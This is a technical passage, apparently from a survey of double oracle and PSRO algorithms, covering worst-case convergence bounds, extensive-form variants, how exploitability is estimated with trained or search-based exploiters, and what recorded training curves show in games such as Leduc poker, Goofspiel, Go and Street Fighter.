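A second theorem shows that the worst-case behaviour can be due to the solver rather than the game. For any such solver and any odd number S up to N, there is a game of N strategies with an equilibrium that uses S of them. In this game, PSRO has the same worst-case behaviour with the given solver, but finds an equilibrium within S + 2 iterations with another solver. Requiring S to be odd excludes little, because symmetric zero-sum games have only equilibria of odd size unless there are special coincidences in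 their payoffs. The six-strategy ring has such a coincidence, and its equilibria use three and six strategies.

A small change to the bigger-number game illustrates the theorem with S = 1. Let the highest number win 1.9 points against every other number. Double oracle still climbs one number at a time, because m + 1 earns 2 against m. If the solver instead mixes the stored numbers equally, the highest number, which is the equilibrium strategy, joins the population at the third iteration, because it earns 1.9 against half 0 and half 1, while the number 2 earns 1.5. Any mixture that plays 0 between 10% and 95% of the time has the same effect.

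In the general proof, the faster solver needs payoffs from the full game, so it is not a practical algorithm. Random mixtures can do some of its work. In the changed game, a mixture drawn uniformly at random has an 85% chance of leading to the highest number. Zhang and colleagues prove that on their adversarial games, Global PSRO's search over K candidate mixtures needs an expected number of additions of at most

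2 + 2S / (1 − (1 − c)^(K − 1))

where c is now a constant between 0 and 1 that depends on the game. With S = 1, c = 0.1 and nine candidates, the limit is 5.5. The search cannot shorten the climb in the original bigger-number game, where no mixture of stored numbers has a best response more than one step up.

### Mixing at every decision

Double oracle needs 2ᵏ plans in the string-guessing game only because it mixes complete plans before play begins. A writer who instead flips a coin for each digit produces each of the 2ᵏ strings with equal probability in k flips.

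*XDO* (McAleer, Lanier and colleagues, 2021) introduces extensive-form double oracle with a game in which player 1 chooses one of two rock-paper-scissors boards and both players then play on that board. Player 2 needs a move for each board, so it has nine plans. The three that use the same move on both boards are enough for an equilibrium. But in the paper's experiments, PSRO with exact best responses and random starting populations added all nine plans in 122 of 150 trials.

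A player who mixes only those three whole plans must also use the same probabilities on both boards. If one board's payoffs required equal probabilities and the other's required playing rock half the time, no weights on the three plans would be right for both.

XDO keeps the restricted game in sequential form. At each information set, a player can mix independently over all the actions that stored policies choose there. The algorithm solves this game approximately, finds each player's best response in the full game, and adds the actions those responses use. A response that improves on the restricted equilibrium must use a new action, so every iteration before the last adds at least one. In Kuhn poker, the two players' starting plans cover 12 of the 24 actions, so XDO stops within 13 iterations. Ordinary double oracle adds whole plans, so the same argument gives a limit of 127 iterations.

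The upper bound on iterations for ordinary double oracle grows exponentially with the number of information sets, but the lower bound in *XDO* is much smaller. It uses a game in which chance picks one of k boards with n actions each, and every board requires its own mixture of actions. A strategy has n − 1 free probabilities per board, or k(n − 1) in all, while a mixture of p plans has only p − 1 free weights. PSRO therefore needs at least k(n − 1) + 1 plans, which is 21 for ten boards with three actions each.

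In Leduc poker, XDO was less exploitable after 7 iterations than PSRO was after 150, but each XDO iteration takes more computation because its restricted game is larger for the same number of policies. Tang and colleagues show that XDO's total work can still be exponential if it halves its error tolerance each time the restricted game grows. The work of solving a game by regret minimisation grows with the inverse square of the tolerance, so each halving multiplies it by four, and twenty halvings multiply it by about 10¹². McAleer and colleagues avoided most of this growth in their experiments by multiplying the tolerance by 0.98 instead of 0.5, so twenty expansions multiply the work by about 2.2. Tang and colleagues propose an alternative, periodic double oracle, which looks for best responses at fixed intervals and whose total work is polynomial in the number of information sets.

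For large games, the neural form of XDO approximates the same idea by letting a player choose at each decision which stored policy will act. *Policy Abstraction and Nash Refinement in Tree-Exploiting PSRO* (Konicki, Chakraborty and Wellman, 2025) describes a method that builds a simplified game tree whose branches are learned policies, so the restricted game keeps its sequence of moves without listing every action.

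### Why ordinary runs may be faster

Researchers built all the worst cases above on purpose. Practical runs have reached strong play within tens or hundreds of iterations. Zhang and Sandholm cite StarCraft and Barrage Stratego, a shorter form of Stratego, as examples. Nobody can calculate exact exploitability in games that large, so strong play in them does not show that exploitability was low.

Small equilibria partly explain why double oracle converges quickly in some games. *Sample-Efficient Regret-Minimizing Double Oracle in Extensive-Form Games* (2024) gives the example of a hold'em player who has the weakest possible hand and faces a large bet. An equilibrium strategy always folds there, so an algorithm that adds actions one at a time never has to explore what follows a call or a raise. But the bigger-number game has the smallest possible equilibrium, with one plan for each player,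 and double oracle still takes exponentially long to find it.

Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) offer an explanation in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*. They propose that games people enjoy have many cycles like rock-paper-scissors among players of medium skill and few among the best, so a diagram of the strategies looks like a spinning top. If a population is large enough to cover the cycles at its own level, any strategy that beats the whole population must come from a higher level. They tested this on nine games, including Go on a small board, tic-tac-toe and StarCraft II, using a table of about 1,000 sampled players for each. Small populations cycled, but above a critical size, training reached the best strategies in almost all the experiments. Blotto did not fit the pattern, since its stronger strategies have to mix more and more options.

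Human chess seems to fit this pattern. *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess* (2021) used games from two online chess sites and found that groups of players who beat one another in cycles were never much larger than 50, and that training converged for populations of 50 or more.

Both studies used fictitious play with a fixed number of stored strategies, not double oracle. They address whether training cycles rather than how long it takes to reach the strongest strategy. The bigger-number game has no cycles, since each number beats every lower one, so a population of one is enough for steady progress. Reaching the highest number still takes 2ᵏ steps.

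Real games can also contain structures like the worst cases. Czarnecki and colleagues prove that Go contains sets of 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strategies whose wins and losses against each other follow any chosen pattern, including that of the bigger-number game. The strategies in the proof identify themselves through a code in their first moves, then win or lose on purpose to match the pattern. Double oracle won't necessarily enter such a set, because it chooses its best responses from all of Go, including strategies that ignore the code and play well. However, no theorem rules out that it will.

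Learned best responses may also behave differently from the exact ones in the lower bounds, as the inexact learner in the bigger-number game would. Zhang and Sandholm prove an exponential lower bound for zero-sum game trees, the class that includes poker, but their proof needs an adversary to choose the starting policies and break every tie. The central open question for these games is whether double oracle can take exponentially many iterations without such an adversary.

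## Estimating exploitability when an exact best response is out of reach

The exploitability figures in the worked examples so far came from exact best responses, which nobody can compute in Go, StarCraft or full-size no-limit poker. In those games, researchers instead train an opponent, or search for one, and report how much it wins. That figure can move in the opposite direction to exploitability.

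### Why an exact best response needs the whole game

To find a best response to a fixed strategy, a program works backwards from the end of the game. At each of the exploiter's information sets, it weights the possible hidden states by how likely the fixed strategy makes them, averages each action's payoff over those states, and passes the best action's value back to the previous decision. In general, the program must visit every branch that the fixed strategy can reach, because a strategy that is sound at millions of decisions may still lose heavily at one.

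The time this takes grows in proportion to the size of the game. Timbers and colleagues give rough sizes, which the table converts into the time for one pass at a billion decision points per second:

| Game | Decision points | Time for one pass |
|---|---|---|
| Limit Texas hold'em | 10¹⁴ | 28 hours |
| No-limit Texas hold'em | 10¹⁶⁰ | 10¹⁵¹ seconds |
| Go | 10¹⁷⁰ | 10¹⁶¹ seconds |

The universe is about 4 × 10¹⁷ seconds old. In Leduc poker, by contrast, an exact best response takes 30 microseconds.

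Some games between these extremes are small by commercial standards but still too large for an exact best response. *NashDreamer* (Holeček and Lisý, 2026) reports exact exploitability for Leduc poker, five-card Goofspiel and a version of tic-tac-toe in which players cannot see each other's marks, using code released in 2025 for the last. It had to estimate exploitability for 13-card Goofspiel and for Battleship on a 5-by-5 board.

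### A lower bound and its shortfall

Suppose a trained opponent b₁ plays against the column player's strategy y, and another, b₂, plays against the row player's strategy x. The estimate of exploitability is

u(b₁, y) − u(x, b₂)

No opponent can earn more than a best response does, so each trained opponent falls short by some amount that is zero or more. Therefore

exploitability = estimate + shortfall of b₁ + shortfall of b₂

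McAleer and colleagues define an ε-best response as one that earns at most ε less than the best response. If both opponents play ε-best responses, the exploitability estimate is at most 2ε too low. But ε is normally unknown when the responses are trained with reinforcement learning.

A high estimate is therefore much more informative than a low one. An estimate of 0.60 means that exploitability is at least 0.60, but a second strategy with an estimate of 0.20 could still be more exploitable. A badly trained opponent may even lose to the strategy it is supposed to exploit, which makes the estimate negative, although exploitability never is. The evaluator can prevent this by letting each player keep its current strategy whenever the trained opponent does worse.

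The same equation explains how a training curve can move the wrong way:

| | True exploitability | Total shortfall | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run A, first checkpoint | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| Run A, second checkpoint | 0.55 | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| Run B, first checkpoint | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Run B, second checkpoint | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.40 |

In run A, the estimate fell even though the strategy got worse, because the exploiter at the second checkpoint was undertrained. In run B, the estimate rose even though the strategy improved, because the exploiter improved more. The estimate follows changes in true exploitability only if the exploiter's shortfall from an exact best response stays roughly constant.

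A learned exploiter can fall further short of an exact best response as training continues, because the strategy becomes harder to learn against. Timbers and colleagues trained an AlphaZero-style chess program and set exploiters against it at several stages. An exploiter learned to beat the version trained for 50,000 steps, but not the versions trained for 100,000 or more. They suspect that the exploiter never won a game against the later versions and so had nothing to learn from. A plot of these results would show the weakness disappearing, but the exploiter's failure is weak evidence that the program had become robust, because even with search the program could not beat the chess engine Stockfish above level 5.

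The gap between estimated and true exploitability can also grow because the best response changes abruptly. If a player chooses rock 34% of the time and the other moves 33% each, the best response is paper. If the extra 1% moves from rock to paper, the best response becomes scissors. Martin and Sandholm point out that an exploiter trained alongside a changing strategy has to relearn its response each time this happens. They suggest keeping several responses and using whichever does best against the current strategy. An evaluator can do the same with exploiters from earlier checkpoints. Testing them again needs no training and, apart from sampling noise, can only bring the estimate closer to the true value.

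### Sampling noise

Even a perfect exploiter's average winnings are estimated from a finite number of games. If each game's payoff is +1 or −1, the average of n results has a standard error of at most 1/√n, or about 0.018 for 3,000 games.

In PSRO, this noise affects every cell of the payoff table, and the solver uses the estimates as if they were exact. Take the earlier game in which A ties with every action, while B ties with A but loses a point to C. Suppose the population holds A and B, and a tie now means that each side has an even chance of winning each game. After 3,000 games, the table might show B ahead of A by 0.018 through chance alone. The solver would then put all the probability on B, and exploitability would be 2. If the table had shown A ahead by the same amount, the solver would have chosen A, and exploitability would be 0.

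Wang and colleagues averaged 1,000 hands per cell in their poker experiments. In Kuhn poker, where the winner of each hand gains 1 or 2 chips, the standard error for evenly matched policies is therefore between 0.03 and 0.06 chips, comparable to the first player's expected loss at equilibrium.

Noise also makes it harder to compare checkpoints. Each estimate is the sum of two exploiters' average results, so the difference between two checkpoints depends on four averages, and its standard error is up to 2/√n, where n is the number of games per exploiter. With 3,000 games, this is 0.037, so a true rise from 0.50 to 0.55 is less than one and a half standard errors. With 6,400 games, the same rise is two standard errors, and with 100,000 it is about eight.

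Choosing the best of several exploiters by their measured payoffs biases the estimate upward. Suppose ten exploiters are equally good and each plays 3,000 games. The highest of the ten measured averages will exceed their true payoff by about 0.028, because the evaluator has picked the luckiest exploiter. The reported figure may then exceed the true exploitability, so it is no longer a lower bound. Estimating the chosen exploiter's payoff from a fresh set of games removes this bias.

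### Trained exploiters

The estimate that takes the least computation is the sum of the payoffs of PSRO's two newest responses against the current mixtures. The evaluator should measure these payoffs in separate games, because the random moves a learner makes to explore affect its reward during training. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, the learner always made at least 10% of its moves at random.

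Estimating exploitability from a method's own trained responses favours methods that train weak responses. If two versions of PSRO have equally exploitable mixtures but one trains stronger responses, that version will have the higher estimated exploitability. A fair comparison needs separate exploiters, trained in the same way against every method's final strategies.

Holeček and Lisý estimated exploitability in their larger games by freezing a trained policy and training ten exploiters against it from each seat. Each exploiter had a different random seed, trained for 3,000 learning steps, and then played 100,000 games. They took the highest result for each seat and added the two. They describe the sum as a lower bound that depends on the training budget, and warn against comparing it with exact values or with estimates from any other budget.

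In 13-card Goofspiel, Holeček and Lisý estimated an exploitability of 0.168 for their own method, which learns a model of the game and trains inside it, and 0.356 for regularized Nash dynamics without such a model. The two methods did not differ noticeably in head-to-head play, which Holeček and Lisý consider the less reliable measure. But the estimates varied widely between training runs, with two standard deviations over ten runs of 0.139 for the first method and 0.291 for the second, so the ranges overlap. The ranges also leave out how far the exploiters fall short of a best response, which might differ between the methods even with equal budgets.

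Exploiters that use the same algorithm may all miss the same weakness. *Mean-Field Diffuser* (2026), which studies games with many agents, instead uses three methods: two reinforcement learning algorithms and a rule that picks the move that looks best one step ahead. Each gets 50,000 training games, and the paper takes the highest result over 1,000 test games as its estimate. It calls this figure "estimated exploitability" to distinguish it from the true value.

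### Local best response in poker

Poker researchers can use knowledge of the game instead of training. Viliam Lisý and Michael Bowling introduced local best response in 2016 to test no-limit poker programs. The method needs the tested program's exact strategy to work out how likely the program is to hold each possible set of cards, given the betting so far. It then looks a short way ahead and estimates the value of the rest of the hand by assuming that the program will call.

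Suppose the pot holds 10 chips and the exploiter is considering a bet of 10. From the program's strategy, the exploiter calculates that the program will fold 60% of the time, and that the exploiter would win 20% of the hands in which the program calls. The bet is then worth

0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (0.2 × 20 − 0.8 × 10) = 4.4 chips

If the exploiter would win 25% of all hands by checking to the end, checking is worth 2.5 chips, so the exploiter bets. The calculation ignores later bets, which is why the result is only a lower bound on what a best response would win.

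Timbers and colleagues report that local best response beat a surprising number of winners of the Annual Computer Poker Competition. They also note that, oddly, in several cases in the original experiments it won more when it could only fold or call than when it could also choose among 56 bet sizes. A true best response can never do worse with more options, but this search can, because extra options give it more chances to act on a wrong estimate.

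### Search-based approximate best response

Timbers and colleagues wanted a method that works without poker knowledge. Their approximate best response, published in 2020, replaces the poker rule with a neural network and the short look-ahead with a longer search.

1. Sample the hidden information, such as the opponent's cards, with the probabilities that the opponent's known strategy implies.
2. Play a simulated game forward from there. If the simulation stops before the game ends, use the network's estimate of the final result.
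3. Repeat this hundreds of times, 800 in their experiments on games with hidden information, and favour the actions that have done best.
4. After the real game, train the network to predict both the actions that the search preferred and the final result.

The exploiter has to sample the hidden cards even though the evaluator could look them up. If it searched with the real cards, it would play as if it could see them and win more than any legitimate best response.

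In small games, Timbers and colleagues compared the results with exact values. They tested random play and the A2C agents that had lost to CFR+:

| Game | Strategy tested | Exploiter's estimates stored in | Exact exploitability | Estimate | Share found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leduc poker | random play | table | 4.74 | 4.72 | 99.6% |
| Leduc poker | random play | network | 4.74 | 4.07 | 86% |
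| Leduc poker | A2C agent | network | 4.78 | 4.46 | 93% |
| Liar's Dice | random play | table | 1.56 | 1.52 | 97% |
| Liar's Dice | random play | network | 1.56 | 1.47 | 94% |
| Liar's Dice | A2C agent | network | 1.58 | 1.53 | 97% |

An exploiter that stores a separate entry for each situation works well here, but the rows with a network are a better guide to large games, which have too many situations to store. In Leduc poker, the A2C agent is only 0.04 more exploitable than random play, but the network-based estimates differ by 0.39, because the exploiter fell short of the true exploitability by twice as much against random play. Using the same kind of exploiter for every strategy therefore does not make the differences between estimates reliable.

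Timbers and colleagues also compared both methods in Texas hold'em, against three simple strategies whose exact exploitability was known. Figures are in big blinds:

| Strategy tested | Exact exploitability | Local best response | Search with a network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always fold | 1.50 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| Always call | 2.33 | 2.31 | 1.61 |
| Random play | 8.80 | 5.69 | 8.71 |

The paper calls the game limit hold'em in one place and no-limit hold'em with four betting options in another. The exact values for always folding and always calling match those Johanson and colleagues calculated for limit hold'em.

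Local best response does well against a player who always calls because it assumes the opponent will do so. Exploiting random play requires planning several bets ahead, which local best response cannot do. Since both figures are lower bounds, an evaluator can run both methods and keep the higher result, which here finds at least 98.9% of the exploitability of each strategy. But the three strategies tested are crude, so this does not show that the combination would work as well against a strong program.

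Search with a network needs far more computation than an exact calculation in games where both are possible. In Leduc poker, it took 150 seconds, five million times as long as calculating the exact best response. For the largest games, Timbers and colleagues used 68 specialised AI chips for a day. The method also requires listing every hidden state the opponent could be in, which is practical for two private cards but not for the hidden pieces in Stratego.

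### Scoring against a fixed pool

A simpler way to estimate exploitability is to play a strategy against an existing pool of opponents, such as hand-written programs or policies from other training runs, and record the worst result. This is again a lower bound, and it falls short by however much more an opponent outside the pool could win.

Wang and colleagues compared estimated and exact exploitability in Leduc poker. They ran PSRO three times with each of three solvers (restricted equilibrium, projected replicator dynamics and the uniform weights of fictitious play) and collected 150 policies per player from every run. Pooling these policies gave a game with 1,350 policies per player and about 1.8 million payoff cells. They estimated the exploitability of each run's mixtures by measuring how much the mixtures could lose to policies in the pool.

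Measuring exploitability within the pool made highly exploitable mixtures look safe and changed the ranking of the methods. Fictitious play clearly had the highest true exploitability, but its exploitability within the pool was low. Wang and colleagues suggest that its policies had trained against a wide range of opponents, so policies from the other methods could not easily beat them. The pool contained few strategies that attacked fictitious play's weaknesses, and adding more runs of the same methods would not necessarily supply such strategies.

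Tournament results also depend on the pool of opponents. In *Alpha-Kitten*, Ananda Kumar (2026) trained agents for the two-player card game Exploding Kittens. Agents that trained partly against fixed outside opponents were the hardest for a random player, a rule-based program and two language models to beat, but their average rank was 17.7 out of 20 in a playoff among trained agents. In a separate round robin of 50 agents, the agent that won the most games ranked only eighth by number of opponents beaten.

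Some of the newest population methods are scored only in this way. *Code-Space Response Oracles*, in which language models write the policies, tests them in rock-paper-scissors matches of 1,000 throws. The paper reports "within population exploitability", meaning the largest loss to any of 43 hand-written bots. This differs from the population exploitability defined earlier because the bots are a test set, not the method's own population.

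The best version lost an average of 25 points per match to the opponent it did worst against, while ordinary PSRO with neural networks lost 423. But if a program chooses each throw by a fixed rule based on the match history, an opponent with a copy of the code could predict every throw and win all 1,000 points. The test bots come from public competitions held around 2000, and the paper acknowledges that the language model's training data probably include strategies for this game, so the test is probably not entirely new to the model.

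In repeated Leduc poker, the pool contained only a near-equilibrium strategy from CFR+, a player who always calls and one who folds whenever possible. The best language-model version lost 4.4 chips per 100 hands to its worst opponent, which was always CFR+. But CFR+ does not try to exploit mistakes, so a dedicated exploiter could win much more.

Li and colleagues warn that brittle agents can do well against fixed opponents by exploiting those opponents' particular flaws. For their own measurements in small games, they calculated exact best responses.

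### Exploiters in Street Fighter and Go

In large games, trained exploiters often find severe weaknesses in agents that look strong by other measures. Ding (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, tested agents in the video game Street Fighter II, with both players controlling the same character. Ding froze the agent with the highest Elo rating from each of five two-player training methods and trained an exploiter against it with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, until the exploiter stopped improving. A sixth agent had trained only against the game's built-in opponent.

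The exploiters won between 88% and 100% of their games against every agent. Ding reports these win rates as exploitability, so an unexploitable agent would score 50%. If a win pays +1 and a loss −1, a win rate w earns 2w − 1 per game, and adding the figures for the two sides of the screen gives the measure used here, which can be at most 2:

| Training method | Elo (left / right) | Exploiter's win rate (left / right) | Exploitability is at least |
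|---|---|---|---|
| League training | 1682 / 1503 | 94% / 94% | 1.76 |
| PSRO | 1262 / 1517 | 97% / 88% | 1.70 |
| Independent learning | 1082 / 1164 | 96% / 91% | 1.74 |
| Two-timescale learning | 1080 / 919 | 96% / 90% | 1.72 |
| Fictitious self-play | 1079 / 1150 | 100% / 95% | 1.90 |
| Built-in opponent only | not rated | 99% / 99% | 1.96 |

Because these lower bounds are close to the maximum, the exploiters cannot be far short of a best response. The league-trained agent on the left side was rated 600 Elo points above the agent from independent learning, in which each player trains against the other's latest version, but their exploitability was nearly the same.

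Ding concludes that the two-player methods make policies more robust than training against the built-in opponent. The evidence is modest because most differences are a few percentage points, win rates vary by up to five points between seeds, and there were only three seeds and one exploiter configuration. The evidence that none of the agents is close to an equilibrium is much stronger. Human testers also beat the agents fairly consistently by defending and kicking low at the right moment.

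The best-known example is in Go. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes how researchers trained adversaries that beat KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs, in more than 97% of games. The adversaries were generally poor players that amateurs could easily beat, but they won by leading KataGo into serious blunders.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then tested three defences: training on hand-made positions of this kind, repeatedly training against new adversaries, and changing the network's architecture. Some defences worked against known attacks, but none held up against newly trained adversaries. Most of the reliable new attacks were variations on the same "cyclic" attack, in which the program's stones form a ring that it wrongly treats as safe. If the researchers had tested the improved programs only against the old adversaries,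 their exploitability estimates would have fallen sharply even though a serious weakness remained.

An exploit may also depend on how the game is programmed. Timbers and colleagues' exploiter beat an AlphaZero-style Go program by filling almost the whole board before passing. The program evaluated the position as a win and passed too, but the software counted stones that human players would have removed as dead, and awarded the game to the exploiter. The program was exploitable in the game as implemented, but this strategy would not have won under human scoring.

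### What to report with an estimate

A published estimate is useful only if readers can judge how far it might fall short of the true value. The most important detail for this is each exploiter's budget, meaning how many games or learning steps it had and, if it used search, how many simulations it ran per move. Timbers and colleagues found that the number of simulations had a massive effect on their results, while many other settings hardly mattered. Showing the estimate at several budgets also helps. If it rises from 0.30 to 0.38 to 0.39 as the budget doubles twice, this kind of exploiter has probably found most of what it can. If it rises from 0.30 to 0.38 to 0.47, the true value may be far higher.

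Readers also need to know how many exploiter seeds the evaluator used and how it combined their results. The highest result gives a tighter lower bound on exploitability than the average, provided that the evaluator measures it again in fresh games. Variation between exploiters comes from the measurement, so the evaluator should report it separately from variation between training runs of the method under test.

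The exploiter's starting point can change the shape of the exploitability curve. An exploiter that starts from random play may never win a game against a strong program, as in the chess experiment, whereas one that starts as a copy of the program initially wins about as often as it loses. If the evaluator trains the first exploiter from scratch and keeps training it against each later checkpoint, the gap between the exploiter and an exact best response may shrink over time, making exploitability appear to rise. Training a new exploiter for every checkpoint, with the same starting point and budget, avoids this.

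For a population, the report must also name the solver that chose the mixture under test, because the same population can score very differently under different solvers. Readers can calculate the sampling error from the number of evaluation games and the size of the payoffs.

Researchers can test the exploiter in a smaller version of the game where exact exploitability can be computed, such as five-card Goofspiel for a study of the 13-card game. A method that finds 86% of the exploitability in the small game will probably not do better in the large one. When exploiters win nothing, it is accurate to report that they found no weakness within a stated budget, but not that exploitability is zero.

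## What recorded training curves show

Exploitability rises in recorded runs of PSRO, and a rise can have several causes. The restricted equilibrium may be a poor mixture, the best responses may be weak, or noise may distort the payoff table or the exploitability estimate. Experiments that compute some of these components exactly can rule out some of the causes.

### From exact to learned best responses

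McAleer and colleagues published the first systematic evidence in 2022. They compared double oracle or PSRO with an anytime method in six settings:

| Setting | Best responses | Payoffs | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random games, 500 actions per player | exact | exact | exact |
| Leduc poker | exact | exact | exact |
| Leduc poker | tabular Q-learning | exact | exact |
| Leduc poker | neural network | 3,000 games per table cell | exact |
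| 13-card Goofspiel | neural network | 3,000 games per table cell | estimated |
| Continuous-action game | neural network | 1,000 games per table cell | estimated |

The curves for double oracle and PSRO show the exploitability of the equilibrium of the restricted game, in which players can use only the strategies already in the population. The curves for the anytime methods show the exploitability of a mixture of those strategies that is close to the least exploitable one.

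In the random games, every payoff was a random number between 0 and 1. Anytime double oracle was far less exploitable than double oracle. Because these experiments involve no learning or sampling, any rise in double oracle's curve must come from the restricted equilibrium. Runs on games like these probably also take a long time to finish, because the equilibria use so many strategies.

In Leduc poker with exact responses, RM-BR double oracle was less exploitable than double oracle for most of the run, and its exploitability did not rise, but both methods ended with about the same exploitability. RM-BR double oracle computed 100 best responses per iteration, so its lead in the middle of the run required much more computation.

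With tabular Q-learning, PSRO's exploitability fluctuated, while Anytime PSRO's was lower and did not rise. Both ended with far higher exploitability than counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR), the standard family of poker-solving algorithms, achieves in Leduc poker. With neural networks, Anytime PSRO was about as exploitable as PSRO but had a much smoother curve.

The smoother curves suggest that the choice of mixture causes much of the fluctuation, since both methods used the same kind of learner. With neural networks, however, Anytime PSRO also trains its opponents against a mixture that changes during the iteration, and it avoids payoff-table noise because it does not need the table. The Leduc curves cannot separate these effects from that of the mixture choice.

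### A run that took five million games to recover

The most striking rise in the 2022 experiments occurred in a two-dimensional "hill-climbing" game in which players choose numbers from a continuous range. PSRO's estimated exploitability rose repeatedly and returned to the level of its randomly initialised starting policy only after about five million training games, enough to train about 50 best responses at 100,000 games each. Anytime PSRO's estimate rarely rose and stayed below PSRO's throughout.

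McAleer and colleagues got these estimates by training a new exploiter from scratch against each checkpoint. A weak exploiter at the first checkpoint could make the starting policy look less exploitable than it was, and so create an apparent rise. This is unlikely to explain the whole pattern, because a randomly initialised policy should be easy to exploit. But the game is a poor guide to how often such rises happen, because an earlier paper introduced it as a simple game in which PSRO does badly.

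In 13-card Goofspiel, Anytime PSRO again had lower estimated exploitability than PSRO, but its curve was only slightly smoother. All these comparisons leave out the games PSRO plays to fill its payoff table, and counting them would make PSRO look worse.

Neither this paper nor its 2024 successor states how many training runs each curve averages, so readers cannot tell whether a small rise would appear in a second run.

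### Where the anytime methods did worse

McAleer and colleagues added Self-Play PSRO to the comparison in 2024. They tested tabular learners on Leduc poker, a tiny Battleship game with 1,573 states, and rock-paper-scissors repeated four times. Self-Play PSRO had much lower exploitability than the other two methods in all three games, from the first iteration on.

Anytime PSRO did less well. Its exploitability was less steady than PSRO's in tiny Battleship. It also varied a lot in an additional test on five-card Goofspiel, where it was lower than PSRO's in the early iterations but ended high. The settings may partly explain this. McAleer and colleagues chose the number of training games and weight updates that minimised Self-Play PSRO's exploitability in Leduc poker after 35 iterations, then used those settings for both Self-Play PSRO and Anytime PSRO in every tabular game. Anytime PSRO might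 have been steadier with settings chosen for Battleship.

Some of the variation may also come from which weights were evaluated. The tabular curves show the exploitability of the final weights in each iteration, but the regret guarantee covers the average of the weights over the iteration. The weight-updating rule, Exp3, tries one stored policy at a time and divides its payoff by the probability of choosing it, so a policy with a probability of 0.02 that earns one point gets a credit of 50. Such jumps affect the average less than the final weights, and the neural-network experiments used the average.

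Self-Play PSRO tended to level off at a higher exploitability than Anytime PSRO, and it did not always beat ordinary PSRO late in training. In some of the additional matrix games, ordinary PSRO ended less exploitable than both newer methods because it solves the restricted game exactly, while they only approximate their mixtures. The plots for these games leave out the starting point, so they don't show whether a method's first iteration was more exploitable than its initial strategy.

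The version of Self-Play PSRO that trains against a restricted equilibrium gives better evidence about why exploitability rises in learned runs. It beat PSRO and Anytime PSRO overall, but its exploitability rose sharply in small Battleship and repeated rock-paper-scissors.

The learning algorithm was the same, so the result suggests that the restricted equilibrium caused those rises. But each new policy trains against the current weights, and McAleer and colleagues note that changing the weights may also have produced less effective policies. Scoring the same stored policies with both kinds of weights would separate the two explanations.

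### Global PSRO at matched budgets

In 2026, Zhang and colleagues compared Global PSRO with PSRO using several solvers, Anytime PSRO, Yao and colleagues' diversity method, and *NeuPL*. Every method had the same number of environment steps, including those PSRO uses to fill its payoff table. Each result averages four runs.

Zhang and colleagues mainly measure population exploitability, which was lowest for Global PSRO in Liar's Dice and Leduc poker. In Kuhn poker, PSRO with a restricted equilibrium was competitive with it and sometimes slightly better. They expected this, because Kuhn poker is so small that the restricted game soon resembles the full one.

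The largest test was 13-card Goofspiel, where population exploitability had to be an estimate. The table gives it at three budgets, doubled to match the sum used here:

| Method | 19.2 million steps | 76.8 million steps | 153.6 million steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global PSRO | 0.61 | 0.11 | 0.09 |
| *NeuPL* with AlphaRank | 0.49 | 0.34 | 0.26 |
| Diversity method with uniform weights | 1.11 | 0.56 | 0.30 |
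| PSRO with AlphaRank | 0.92 | 0.38 | 0.36 |
| Anytime PSRO | 0.81 | 0.45 | 0.38 |
| PSRO with restricted equilibrium | 1.16 | 0.57 | 0.39 |
| PSRO with uniform weights | 1.00 | 0.55 | 0.46 |
| PSRO with projected replicator dynamics | 1.33 | 1.00 | 0.73 |

Ten of the fourteen methods in the full comparison only add fixed policies, so any rise in their estimated exploitability must be measurement error. The estimates for five of them rise at least once, and the largest rise, for PSRO with uniform weights, is from 0.40 to 0.51. Differences of about 0.1 between methods are therefore within the error, and the table does not reliably rank Anytime PSRO against PSRO with a restricted equilibrium, AlphaRank or uniform weights. Global PSRO's final lead of 0.17 over the nearest competitor is larger than this error.

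The estimates may also be biased because Zhang and colleagues measured population exploitability with the same kind of learning opponent that Global PSRO uses to choose its policies, though with a larger budget. If this kind of opponent tends to miss some weakness, Global PSRO could select policies that have it, and the final evaluation would miss it too. The results in Liar's Dice and Leduc poker reduce this concern, because exploitability can be calculated exactly in those games.

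Zhang and colleagues also removed parts of the method one at a time. Performance fell most when Global PSRO considered only the response to the restricted equilibrium, or when it picked one of its candidates at random. Replacing the estimated scores with exact ones helped only modestly. These results suggest that most of the gain comes from choosing among several candidates, and that the estimated scores are accurate enough for that choice.

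Global PSRO also ended lowest when the methods were compared by the exploitability of the mixture each one reports. This comparison gives less information about the populations, because Global PSRO reports the mixture from its evaluation step, whose exploitability is close to the lowest its population allows. Some of its lead over methods that report a restricted equilibrium may therefore come from a better choice of mixture.

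### The same population scored in two ways

The November 2026 experiments on virtual double oracle show how much the choice of which strategy to evaluate matters. Wang and colleagues measured the exploitability of the players' average strategies over the whole run, and that of the equilibrium of the game restricted to the policies found during the run. They computed both scores using exact best responses in the full game.

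The next table compares virtual double oracle with online double oracle after 200 best responses per player, in runs where the training responses were also exact. Each figure is the sum of both players' gains, divided by the largest payoff in the game. The figures are averages over ten runs, or five for Goofspiel, Liar's Dice and the eight-card version of Leduc poker.

| Game | Online: average play | Online: restricted equilibrium | Virtual: average play | Virtual: restricted equilibrium | Double oracle |
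|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leduc poker | 0.028 | 0.103 | 0.019 | 0.054 | 0.010 |
| Leduc poker, eight cards | 0.028 | 0.087 | 0.016 | 0.043 | 0.010 |
| Four-card Goofspiel | 0.344 | 0.732 | 0.260 | 0.362 | 0.024 |
| Liar's Dice, five-sided dice | 0.666 | 1.232 | 0.498 | 0.910 | 0.208 |
| Blotto | 0.052 | 0.105 | 0.183 | 0.016 | 0 |
| Kuhn poker | 0.004 | 0 | 0.004 | 0 | 0 |

In the first four games, the restricted equilibrium was 1.4 to 3.6 times as exploitable as the average play from the same run. The experiment had no weak responses or noisy payoffs to explain the difference, so the restricted equilibrium was a worse mixture of the policies found.

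In Kuhn poker, the restricted equilibrium was less exploitable than the average. Once a population is rich enough, its restricted equilibrium has zero exploitability in the full game, while the average still includes early play. Virtual double oracle shows a similar pattern in Blotto.

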